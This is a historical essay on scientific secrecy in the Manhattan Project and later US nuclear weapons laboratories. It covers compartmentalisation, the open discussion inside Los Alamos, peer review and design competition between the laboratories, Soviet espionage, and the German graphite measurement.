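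Quist's best evidence about compartments is that news travels differently in open and classified research. In open research, it often arrives through a "technological gatekeeper", a member of staff who keeps up with outside work and tells colleagues about it informally. In classified research, information mostly moves in written reports, and no gatekeeper is apparent. Quist suggests that the need-to-know rule may be the reason, since it can stop a scientist from discussing a problem with a gatekeeper in another group, even one with the same clearance. Commercial rivals can be less strict. Quist cites Eric von Hippel's finding that engineers in competing firms sometimes help each other with technical problems if the help is not crucial to their employer's advantage and they expect help in return. These engineers decide for themselves what is safe to share, and unlike a security office, they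 understand the technical problem.

Quist writes that limited peer review may cause some of the most expensive consequences of secrecy. External secrecy reduces the possible reviewers from the world's specialists to a few cleared people, perhaps none of whom know the field well enough, and compartments reduce the number further.

Quist also thinks that secrecy could weaken scientists' motivation, because many of them work for the respect of their peers. Groves believed the opposite. Each may have been right about different people, since an engineer with a production target can more easily do without the admiration of physicists abroad than a young theorist can.

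The evidence on recruitment is a little firmer. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, said it had trouble finding staff because scientists feared they could never publish. A Defense Department report of 1970 found that highly classified laboratories were finding it harder to hire the most brilliant people. But in the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that its best weapons scientists would leave if the country stopped testing bombs. If he was right, some scientists found the work attractive enough to accept the secrecy.

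Much of Quist's evidence is the judgement of officials and research managers, and he often writes only that secrecy "may" or "could" have an effect. He makes a good case that secrecy harms science, but says little about how much. Critics of compartments should also cite him with care, because secrecy does not always involve internal barriers, and a scientist who cannot publish may still be free to talk to everyone in the building.

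### Security by achievement

Some critics argued that openness would make the United States safer as well as more productive. In November 1945 the physicist Louis Ridenour contrasted "security by achievement" with "security by concealment". On this view a country is secure because it is ahead, and secrecy can slow its own research more than it slows its rivals'. Bush argued the same year that overcoming future enemies would depend on scientific advances, which would come faster if knowledge spread than if the government kept restricting it.

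A committee under Groves's adviser Tolman reached a similar view in 1945, when it considered which of the project's results the government should release. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who had worked on declassification from the start, quotes its first report. The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could "in any long term contribute to the national security". It thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country disastrously in about twenty years.

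The value of secrecy depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy sets a rival back once by two years but slows a country's own research by a fifth for as long as it continues. After five years, the country has lost one year of progress and is still a year better off relative to its rival. After ten years, the gain and the loss cancel out, and after twenty, the country has lost four years of progress in exchange for the same two-year delay. This pattern fits the committee's view that delaying a rival is worth most when war is near.

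Secrecy may also delay a rival by less than its supporters expect. Quist notes that in 1939 three groups in three countries estimated, within a few weeks of each other, the number of neutrons released in fission. When many laboratories are close to a result, hiding it may gain only months. Yet withholding a single figure can matter for years, as it may have with Columbia's measurement of carbon.

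The idea returned during the Cold War in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a panel that examined how the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. The panel found a serious leak, but saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more damage. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment" as a general strategy, but still wanted to protect practical know-how in some fast-moving fields. Such know-how is hard to pick up from a published paper, because people learn it by working alongside those who have it. The panel also thought that secrecy within the Soviet Union reduced the value of what Soviet scientists learned abroad, since they could not easily pass it on to weapons designers.

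The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner made the main objection to openness after a 1955 conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where Soviet and American scientists exchanged information. They wrote that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew while the Americans remained ignorant of what it discovered. A country that publishes everything has only its own results and whatever others release, while a secretive rival has all of that plus the discoveries it withholds. Supporters of openness answered that the United States, with its resources and technical ability, could make better use of any idea than anyone else. That was easy to believe in 1945, but it becomes less convincing as a rival's industry catches up.

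Seitz and Wigner's objection concerns external secrecy. When scientists in Chicago share their findings with Los Alamos, a foreign government learns of them only if someone inside the project passes them on. A country could therefore accept the objection completely, publish nothing, and still let its own scientists talk to each other, though any spy among them would then have more to steal.

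## The middle position: closed to the outside, open inside

People who take the middle position agree with Groves that a project should keep its information from outsiders, but they agree with his critics that colleagues should be able to share it. Los Alamos adopted this approach in 1943. Oppenheimer accepted tighter restrictions on outside contact than a wartime laboratory would normally have had, and in return his scientists could discuss nearly all of their work with one another.

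### The bargain at Los Alamos

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official record, sets out the reasoning for this policy. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume in 1946, had handled personnel security for Oppenheimer, so he was describing a policy he had helped to run. He explained that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to work together on problems, many of which nobody could foresee, and finish by the time usable amounts of uranium-235 or plutonium arrived. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer wanted had already done other war research and were "vigorously opposed to compartmentalization". They and the Army settled on freedom inside the laboratory, with harsher restrictions around it than might otherwise have seemed necessary.

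An isolated site made this possible. Los Alamos stood on a mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe, with cliffs on its eastern edge. The location kept strangers out and separated the scientists from friends and colleagues through whom secrets might have spread.

Groves had first planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Oppenheimer did not much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit objected strongly. Groves backed down but reserved the right to put them in uniform later, which he never did. He also made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy within the laboratory, with an intelligence officer to advise him, so soldiers would not decide what one scientist could tell another. But Oppenheimer would have to answer for any failure, and he feared that lapses would give the Army a reason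 to take over. Night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

The residents gave up much of their personal freedom. Until the autumn of 1944 they could not leave a small local area or meet acquaintances from outside, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. A few thought these rules too lax, and nobody liked how they defined an emergency. A wire fence nine and a half feet high, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, enclosed the Technical Area where the scientists worked, and a second fence enclosed the whole town. In 1943 a rumour spread that somebody was secretly opening letters, and Oppenheimer could not promise that it was false. Groves investigated and found no evidence of this, but by then many of the staff were asking for official mail censorship, which started in December.

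### Badges, lectures and the colloquium

Inside the fence, badges determined which areas people could enter. Staff scientists, group leaders and other key people wore badges of one colour, while less senior technical workers, clerks and builders wore another. The outlying test sites admitted only people on a list of names and badge numbers.

By June 1943 Oppenheimer had also settled who could read secret papers. People could see information if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular items, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. This was still a kind of need-to-know rule, but it is much easier to show that a paper would help than that a task requires it. The people applying the rule were also scientists who understood the work. The criterion about keeping secrets made sense after the neptunium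 paper of 1940, whose authors had not connected their result with fission. Nobody regulated conversation, beyond urging people to think before they spoke.

New scientists learned the project's purpose at the start. In April 1943 Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist from Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley, gave five introductory lectures to a few dozen of them. He told them that they were there to build a bomb, and explained how the chain reaction would work, how much energy it might release and which measurements were still missing. Many had worked at separate universities on one part of the problem without knowing how it fitted with the rest. After the lectures, they could judge how precise a measurement had to be, or suggest a more useful one. Condon, who would resign within weeks, wrote up the notes.

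The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium for its staff members, who had a scientific degree or equivalent training. The laboratory presumed that they could contribute to a general discussion or benefit from one. Technicians could not attend, though Richard Feynman later got permission to tell the technicians in his computing group what their calculations were for.

Los Alamos veterans remembered the colloquium as a place where people solved problems. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, the physicist Ben Diven recalls that group leaders would describe their problems, and that very often someone outside the group would come up with an important idea. Haskell Sheinberg remembers speakers ending with a list of their major problems and asking who could help.

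Hawkins and colleagues thought the colloquium was the hardest of the laboratory's channels to justify on narrowly technical grounds, since groups and divisions had their own meetings and reports. They saw its value more in maintaining a sense of common effort. At one session in July 1943, for example, Oppenheimer read out a letter of thanks from Roosevelt. Both accounts may be true, but Diven and Sheinberg were looking back after many years, and neither described a particular problem that the colloquium solved. The evidence that it helped morale is somewhat better than the evidence that it sped up the work.

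### Groves's objections

Groves complained that there was too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting only scientists.

Groves had reason to worry about the colloquium. Hawkins and colleagues conceded that it seemed to present a greater security hazard than any other channel, because anyone who went regularly would get a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. The colloquium was meant to provide that picture, so it could not serve its purpose if speakers held back essential science. They could avoid many matters of great tactical value but little scientific interest, and they sometimes left out figures. Diven's recollection that everything could be discussed is therefore a little too strong, but a spy in the audience would still have learned a great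 deal.

The imagined project of 1,000 people roughly illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each of its ten compartments contains ten scientists, and these 100 people meet every week and learn everything. The meeting lets 4,500 more pairs of people talk. That is only 1% of the 450,000 pairs the compartments had kept apart, though these pairs probably have the most to say to each other. But the chance that somebody leaks the whole secret rises from 4%, when only twenty coordinators know everything, to about 18%. With 300 people at the meeting, it is 45%. Diven guessed that some hundreds of people were entitled to attend the real colloquium, and the laboratory's working population doubled about every nine months, so the risk grew as the war went on.

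Excluding the technicians made the group smaller, but it still included the scientists, who were the most likely targets for recruitment. A censor may catch a careless letter, and travel rules make it harder to meet a courier, but fences and censors do little to stop a physicist who understands the bomb from carrying the main ideas out in his head. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union.

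### Where the openness stopped

Groves treated the project's other sites as outsiders to Los Alamos for most purposes. Only three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of when large amounts of bomb material would be ready. In the summer of 1943 those estimates were so vague and contradictory that the laboratory's governing board said it could not draw up a schedule. The board wanted a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, but in November it got permission for Oppenheimer to visit instead.

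Even on the mesa, most of the Army officers who ran the town did not know what the laboratory was doing. Officials of the University of California, which held the contract to operate it, took no part in technical discussions. Anyone running a project on the middle position must therefore decide where "inside" ends. If information is shared freely only within each site, most of a large project's compartments remain.

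The laboratory did admit some outsiders as critics. Groves appointed a reviewing committee under W. K. Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its members took part in two weeks of technical conferences that followed Serber's lectures. They approved Oppenheimer's security policy and called for much more work on ordnance and engineering, which they estimated would require doubling the project's staff.

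Los Alamos had many able people who could talk to each other freely, but it still needed visitors to fill gaps in its knowledge. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr came in December 1943 under the name Nicholas Baker. By then the physicists were so busy with small practical problems that they had neglected the fission process, which made some of their predictions unreliable. Bohr's interest led to new experiments and calculations that cleared up many of the open questions. He also revived the discussion of how to assemble the bomb, which confirmed the method the laboratory had already chosen. Another visitor, the British scientist Geoffrey Taylor, brought an understanding of fluid motion that the laboratory's nuclear physicists lacked.

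### Critics with clearances

After the war, secret weapons research needed permanent substitutes for the readers and rivals that open science provides. The simplest substitutes are classified journals and conferences. They work much like ordinary ones, except that every author, referee and listener needs a clearance, so results can reach other sites but the audience stays small.

Outside advisers with security clearances are another substitute. The JASON group, whose members are mostly university scientists, has reviewed many of the weapons laboratories' activities. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a National Academies study ordered by Congress, distinguishes such reviews from peer review in the strict sense, in which the reviewer could have done the work under review. A JASON member may come from another discipline and may miss a technical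 slip that a weapons designer would catch, but is less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

The government also opened a rival to Los Alamos, a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Teller and others had campaigned for it because they thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Supporters also expected competition to make both laboratories more inventive and less prone to blind spots. Livermore deliberately worked on different designs, and the first few it tested, in 1953 and 1954, failed. Over the following decades, the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions, which according to the National Academies produced much smaller and lighter warheads as well as safer ones. In one case, Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion was not feasible, after researchers at Livermore had begun preliminary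 tests.

The laboratories spent more effort competing than checking each other's work. In the hearing record *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (House Armed Services Committee, 2016), Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the 2015 study, says that reviews between the laboratories became much more common after Livermore's early failures. They were still less frequent and less formal than they are now. The United States also carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, which could expose a bad design even if reviewers had missed its flaws. Some results differed strikingly from the best predictions. The Cold War record therefore provides little evidence of how well secret criticism works when no experiment can settle the matter.

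### The 2015 study

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories then had to rely much more on reviews. The National Academies' committee examined how well those reviews worked. All of its members held clearances. They visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, and discussed classified details with managers and staff.

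Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, according to the National Academies, and about half involved only its own people. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter included someone from outside the weapons complex. The two laboratories used different computer codes and physics models, so they had more reason to trust their predictions for a weapon when these agreed. They tried to find out the reason for any differences. Under a programme begun in 2008, a director could also ask a team at the other laboratory to assess one of his weapons independently and report directly to him.

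The committee's best example of a caught mistake came from Sandia, where staff made a mathematical error in work on a safety signal for a warhead's arming and firing system. Several in-house reviews missed the error, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it, and the US Air Force made changes in response. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted.

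The committee concluded that peer review at the three laboratories was "healthy and robust", but it was deeply concerned about the state of design competition because the laboratories had not carried a competing design through to a prototype since 1992.

The National Academies also found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and warned that a panel made up only of insiders may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses. Its committee suggested that much of the benefit comes before a review starts, when designers recalculate everything and find their own mistakes. If so, even a mediocre panel may be worth having, and counting the errors reviewers find will understate the benefit of a review.

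The committee also looked for problems that peer review had missed, but reported no clear examples. This is weak evidence, because without nuclear tests a mistake that every reviewer missed would probably stay hidden. The laboratories also had some influence over what the committee heard. They chose suitable speakers and topics in response to its questions, their senior managers attended the meetings, and the agency that ran the laboratories sponsored the study. Several committee members had ties to the laboratories, which gave them expertise but made them less independent. At the hearing, Peercy acknowledged that some scientists who reviewed the draft did not fully support its conclusions. The National Academies keep reviewers' comments confidential.

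The study also warned that openness between laboratories can make errors harder to catch. Staff were moving between Los Alamos and Livermore, and the government was encouraging the two to share codes and methods. Some observers feared that this would erode their independence, since two teams that use the same code can make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. The committee wanted both laboratories to keep separate design teams with different methods so that each could check the other's work.

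### The 1999 report on security

The laboratories had been judged much more harshly on their security. In March 1999, during a public row over suspected Chinese espionage, President Bill Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine it. Over 90 days, a panel interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five sites. The board's report (1999) concluded that the Department of Energy, which was responsible for the laboratories, had embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

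The panel from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had few complaints about the guards and fences, but it found serious weaknesses in checks on staff, the protection of documents and computer files, and counter-intelligence. In the department's early years, for example, classified papers describing the most advanced nuclear weapons had turned up on library shelves open to the public at Los Alamos. The panel blamed confused lines of authority, frequent changes of leadership (nine energy secretaries in 22 years) and the attitude of many managers, which ranged from grudging acceptance of security rules to "smug disregard".

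This is awkward for the middle position, which relies mainly on the outer barrier. If people who talk freely at work also become careless about what leaves the building, openness inside will weaken that barrier. The unlocked documents at wartime Los Alamos suggest that such carelessness was not new. However, the panel did not compare more open laboratories with less open ones, and much of its criticism was about management. It also called the actual damage from the lapses unknown and possibly unknowable, and criticised people who had presented possible damage as probable disaster.

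The panel argued that the country could have both good science and good security. It cited NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as organisations that had managed both, and called the previous twenty years "a controlled experiment of a sort". That phrase overstates how comparable the institutions were, because neither agency designs nuclear weapons, and foreign spies may well have tried harder to penetrate the laboratories that do.

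The panel recommended moving the weapons work to a more autonomous agency, and Congress soon set up the National Nuclear Security Administration. Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality* reports that a later National Research Council study found a "breakdown of trust", which the council's committee blamed on intrusive oversight that had grown out of past security and safety concerns at one of the laboratories. Tightening the outer barrier can therefore damage the research it is meant to protect, even when scientists can still talk freely to one another.

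### What the position needs

A closed project can criticise itself only if it has enough cleared experts. Los Alamos and Livermore can review each other because each could do the other's work. Sandia has no such counterpart, and the committee learned that outside experts only occasionally joined reviews of its components, although Sandia's new guidance called for them. The number of qualified reviewers may also shrink. In 2015 the committee expected that within about a decade nobody at Los Alamos or Livermore would have first-hand experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon. Representative Jim Cooper pointed out at the hearing that some brilliant people refuse to work on nuclear weapons, which reduces the number further.

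Reviewers should also have no stake in the result. In a competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by defence officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it caused resentment between the laboratories that was still there in 2015. The assessments that one laboratory's director requests from the other laboratory have caused much less trouble. No funding depends on them and neither side wins or loses, which some current and former directors considered an important reason for the assessments' success. Rivals have good reason to look for each other's mistakes, but also to exaggerate them, and a team that suspects exaggeration will be slower to admit a real mistake.

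Finding a mistake achieves little unless someone with the authority to correct it is persuaded. One review at Sandia identified a problem, but its results were not solid enough to convince the production team to pay for a full solution. In other cases the Air Force or Navy did not make the changes that reviewers recommended, perhaps because of the cost. Such refusals may be sensible, since reviewers do not have to pay for what they propose. But the decision should be made by someone who will suffer if the reviewers are right. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore are in that position, because each must write to the President every year about the condition of the weapons his laboratory designed. Groves was also in that position when he received the Lewis committee's report in 1943, since he was responsible for delivering the bomb and could approve the extra staff.

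## Whom the barriers kept out

Germany seems to have learned nothing useful about the Manhattan Project, while the Soviet Union learned a great deal. Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing what it was. A group's ignorance is evidence that the barriers worked only if the group tried to find out and the barriers stopped it.

### The official counts

The Army's secret history of the project's security dates from December 1945, according to *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014). *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the history's figures. Counter-intelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage.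 They had investigated leaks since September 1943, opening more than fifty leak cases a month on average.

Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some had little to do with the project. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

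The figures for espionage and sabotage are for suspected cases. The National Counterintelligence Center writes of about a hundred "instances" of espionage, but the Army's history calls them suspected cases. Investigators never definitely traced any sabotage to an enemy. At Oak Ridge, somebody drove nails through the rubber covering of power cables to the gaseous diffusion plant. The evidence pointed to disgruntled employees, but nobody ever identified them.

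The counts also leave out every spy whom nobody suspected. The Army's historians believed that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information", but Aftergood (2014) quotes this claim as a mistake in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Groves's security forces tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*).

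### Germany and Japan

The project's leaders expected a vigorous German espionage campaign but found no evidence of one. Early in 1944 the committee overseeing the project reported only "suspicious indications". This is weak evidence that there was no German espionage, because the project's security officers missed Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

Better evidence came from Germany. At the end of the war the Allies captured hundreds of German research reports and secretly recorded German physicists held at Farm Hall, a house in England. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist among them, tried to calculate how much uranium a bomb needs and got it badly wrong. Popp and de Klerk (2023) conclude in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that he had never made the calculation before. A spy with even moderate access to Los Alamos could have given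 him the answer.

Germany had little use for such a spy. Popp and de Klerk estimate that its uranium project involved fewer than 100 people at 22 institutes in 12 cities and cost about two million dollars in total, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. According to the historian Mark Walker, Nazi officials and scientists did not believe anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes this as the generally accepted explanation.

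Groves's barriers cannot have caused the German decisions about the bomb, because those decisions came before he arrived in September 1942. The German Army reviewed its project in February and then handed it to civilian control. In June, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded that Germany would not have a bomb during the war. The US Army set up the Manhattan District that same month. The earlier silence of the physics journals might have contributed to the German decisions.

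Secrecy may still have kept Germany from deciding to build a bomb. Popp and de Klerk estimate that several plutonium bombs would have cost Germany about 100 million Reichsmarks, compared with two billion for its rockets, and they do not rule out that it could have finished a few. News that the Americans were building whole towns to make a bomb might have persuaded Speer that the job was feasible. The most valuable secret was therefore the project's existence and scale. Compartments helped to protect it, but so did press censorship and remote sites, and nobody knows how well the compartments would have worked against a serious German spying effort.

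The neptunium paper that Szilard's friends had failed to stop reached Berlin in July or August 1940. German physicists learned from it that a reactor would produce element 94, later named plutonium, which could serve as an explosive. They did no experiments on the element, so the leak did little for Germany. Popp and de Klerk think the scientists deliberately held back to avoid interesting politicians in a bomb, a more charitable and more disputed explanation than Walker's.

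No evidence of Japanese espionage turned up either. Japan did interrupt the project once, apparently by accident. On 10 March 1945 one of the bomb-carrying balloons it had sent across the Pacific struck a power line in the north-west, and automatic safety devices briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford.

### The graphite measurement

If any withheld fact changed the German programme, it was probably Fermi and Anderson's 1940 measurement, at Columbia, of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross section, and a lower figure is better. Fermi and Anderson found a value of 3.0 millibarns.

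Heisenberg had predicted the same value. To check it, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured the neutron absorption of a sphere of Siemens graphite in January 1941 and got 9.2 millibarns. They burned a sample, measured the ash to allow for impurities, and concluded that carbon itself accounted for 7.5, two and a half times the Columbia figure. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not multiply neutrons if the value was above 7.8. Bothe decided that graphite was unsuitable, and the Germans turned to heavy water. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

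Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that German graphite really was too impure. Both countries' physicists used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about a fifth too high. With that corrected, the Siemens graphite comes out at 7.7 millibarns, the best American graphite at 4.1 and pure carbon at about 3.2. The impurities in the German material therefore absorbed nearly five times as much as those in the American. (The Columbia figure of 3.0 was close to the truth largely by luck, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.)

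Boron impurities caused most of the error in Bothe's graphite measurement. Much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so Bothe could not find it in his ash. Fermi ran into the same puzzle in the same month, and Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen detected the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German Army distributed research reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. But the Army knew about the boron by the time of its February 1942 review, and it still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

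If that judgement was right, Bothe would have learned from the American figure that his graphite was impure, but he would still have had no purer material. The Americans relied on an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of coke of any kind.

Popp and de Klerk disagree, finding the decision against carbon scientifically unconvincing and blaming it for a two-year delay. They cite 1947 letters in which Siemens said it could have made purer graphite, and a 1980 analysis that found more of the existing graphite would have been enough. Park and colleagues reply that Siemens probably meant a heat treatment that removes other impurities but leaves the boron, and that the larger reactor would have been impractical.

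Park and colleagues have the stronger case on purity. Their modern simulation, using Hanle's boron measurement, reproduced the absorption in Bothe's raw data to within one per cent. The withheld figure therefore probably mattered less than Weart supposed, though publishing it might have encouraged the Germans to look for better carbon while they still had time. The episode is evidence about external secrecy, since compartments inside the American work played no part in it.

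### What the Soviet Union took

Soviet intelligence knew of plans for an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project began. Britain secretly decided in 1941 to start work on one, and within days an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. In the United States, Soviet agents could pose as diplomats or officials handling wartime aid, and they recruited helpers among American Communists and their sympathisers.

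Soviet intelligence first reached the project at Berkeley. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory to keep his job there so he could learn about the secret work. The employee and several others passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. American agents found out early in 1943. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless postings where it could watch them. Later another scientist from the laboratory told Soviet officials about the reactor process, some of the chemistry and the arrival of British colleagues.

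In Chicago, a Soviet agent trained as an engineer obtained considerable technical information from the Metallurgical Laboratory before the FBI discovered him in April 1944. He was probably Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes Adams's meetings with the scientist Clarence Hiskey. When the FBI secretly searched Adams's New York apartment in 1944, it found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes name George Koval, another Soviet military intelligence agent, and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, as possible sources of the notes. Both worked at Oak Ridge.

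At the end of 1944 Seborer moved to Los Alamos, where at least three other people were spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had been giving the Soviets secrets since 1941, when he joined the British bomb project. He did not confess until 1950, and his courier then led the FBI to Greenglass. The FBI first heard about Seborer in the mid-1950s, from an informant in the American Communist Party, and by then he was living in the Soviet bloc. The older official history omits Hall and Seborer, and it wrongly dates Fuchs's first disclosure to June 1945 and American agents' discovery of the spying at Los Alamos to that summer.

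The spies' jobs gave them very different kinds of access. Several worked on the implosion bomb, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a plutonium core until it detonates.

| Spy | Post | What he could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist at Los Alamos | The design of the implosion bomb as a whole |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | His own work on the plutonium bomb and the laboratory's scientific discussions |
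| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Models of the explosive lenses that he machined, and part of the triggering mechanism |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | The bomb's firing circuit and some test instruments |
| George Koval | Soldier at Oak Ridge | Areas across the site where he monitored radiation |

### Did open discussion cause the leaks?

Four of these five men worked at the site with the freest discussion, but given the access they had, this is much less clear support for Groves than it seems.

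Fuchs needed most of what he knew for his work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), he wrote reports with Hans Bethe, who headed his division, and knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it. Under a strict need-to-know rule, he would have learned less about some other subjects but would still have known about the bomb.

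Greenglass and Seborer were technicians, so Oppenheimer's compromise with Groves kept them out of the weekly colloquium. Greenglass's job in the machine shop, not lectures, enabled him to give the Soviets a physical sample of part of the triggering mechanism. The laboratory judges that Seborer had only a limited view of the project as a whole.

Hall is the best example in support of Groves's policy of compartmentalisation. He was a junior member of the scientific staff, and a stricter laboratory could have confined him to his own experiments. Openness probably gave him more information to pass on. A second report on the same weapon was valuable because it let the Soviets check what Fuchs had told them.

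Information also leaked from Berkeley and Chicago, where discussion was less free than at Los Alamos. Soviet intelligence had good reason to concentrate on Los Alamos whatever its rules were, since the laboratory was designing the weapon. There was no second bomb laboratory, equally attractive to spies but strictly compartmentalised, to allow a fair comparison.

The laboratory's historians think Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful, which supports Groves's principle that the damage a spy can do depends on how much he knows. But the project could have limited Fuchs's knowledge only by giving up much of his work, and it had no reason to do so while it trusted him. Greenglass's case is harder to reconcile with the jigsaw argument. He held only a few pieces, but they were worth stealing because he could hand over an object as well as describe it.

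Compartments also did little to help catch spies. Agents uncovered the Berkeley and Chicago networks mainly by investigating Communists and Soviet officials. A spy who takes only the information he receives for his own work breaks no access rule, so security officers see nothing unusual.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). Historians credit espionage with saving the Soviets one to two years, according to MiGFlug's popular account *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. On that estimate, the test would have come between the summers of 1950 and 1951 without the spies.

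A stolen design probably spares its new owners many false starts, but they still have to build it. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, quote the historian Michael Gordin's observation that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones. So Soviet engineers had to work out the properties of their own materials, even in the few cases where they had full American details. They also had a legal source, Smyth's official account, which appeared in Russian in 1946.

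By this estimate, better internal barriers would have prolonged the US nuclear monopoly by roughly one or two years if they had stopped every wartime spy. Realistic barriers would have gained less time, because Fuchs and Greenglass needed much of what they passed on for their own work.

### What outsiders worked out

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet nuclear physicist, discovered the secret without a spy. Early in 1942 he looked for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that American journals no longer carried work on the subject. He took this as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence already had reports from Britain, so his letter probably reinforced a warning the government had received. Stricter secrecy would not have made his inference harder, because he drew it from the lack of publications.

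Suppliers could also guess what an order was for. In 1940 Szilard was pressing National Carbon, a manufacturer, for graphite with as little boron as possible. Park and colleagues found that Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the company, had a doctorate from Berkeley and knew that boron absorbs neutrons. People at the firm speculated about the graphite's purpose. Splitting an order among several companies may hide its purpose from a purchasing clerk, but an expert can sometimes infer it from a single specification.

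In January 1945 seven prominent Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers were alarmed and looked for a leak. According to Wellerstein, the visitors said they had simply deduced the project's existence, as any technical person might have done.

Even attempts at concealment revealed information. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium or other listed substances. Groves had worried that such a request might do more harm than good, because it revealed to thousands of journalists which subjects mattered. He accepted it after the censors insisted that nothing else would keep the project out of the press. Even so, later that year Tennessee newspapers printed an official's remark that the Oak Ridge works were secretly making a weapon that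 might end the war.

### Congress

Stalin reportedly knew about the Manhattan Project long before Truman did. As a senator, Truman had tried to examine the project's spending. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that Truman's Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship quickly had the item withdrawn.

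In 1944 the War Department briefed seven congressional leaders, little more than one per cent of the 531 members of Congress. At the first meeting, in House Speaker Sam Rayburn's office, three of them pledged their support and promised to handle the money in committee so that nobody would disclose its purpose. The other four, all senators, promised in June to prevent public discussion. For the rest of the year most members accepted their leaders' word that the work was secret and necessary.

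Representative Engel persisted despite Stimson's refusal and eventually gained access. In 1943, War Department officials had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge. When he threatened the budget in February 1945, Stimson won him over with the help of John Taber, another member of the Appropriations Committee, and a promise that he could see some of the project's outside installations. In May, Engel, Taber and three colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge, where Groves guided them, and returned convinced that the government had spent the money well.

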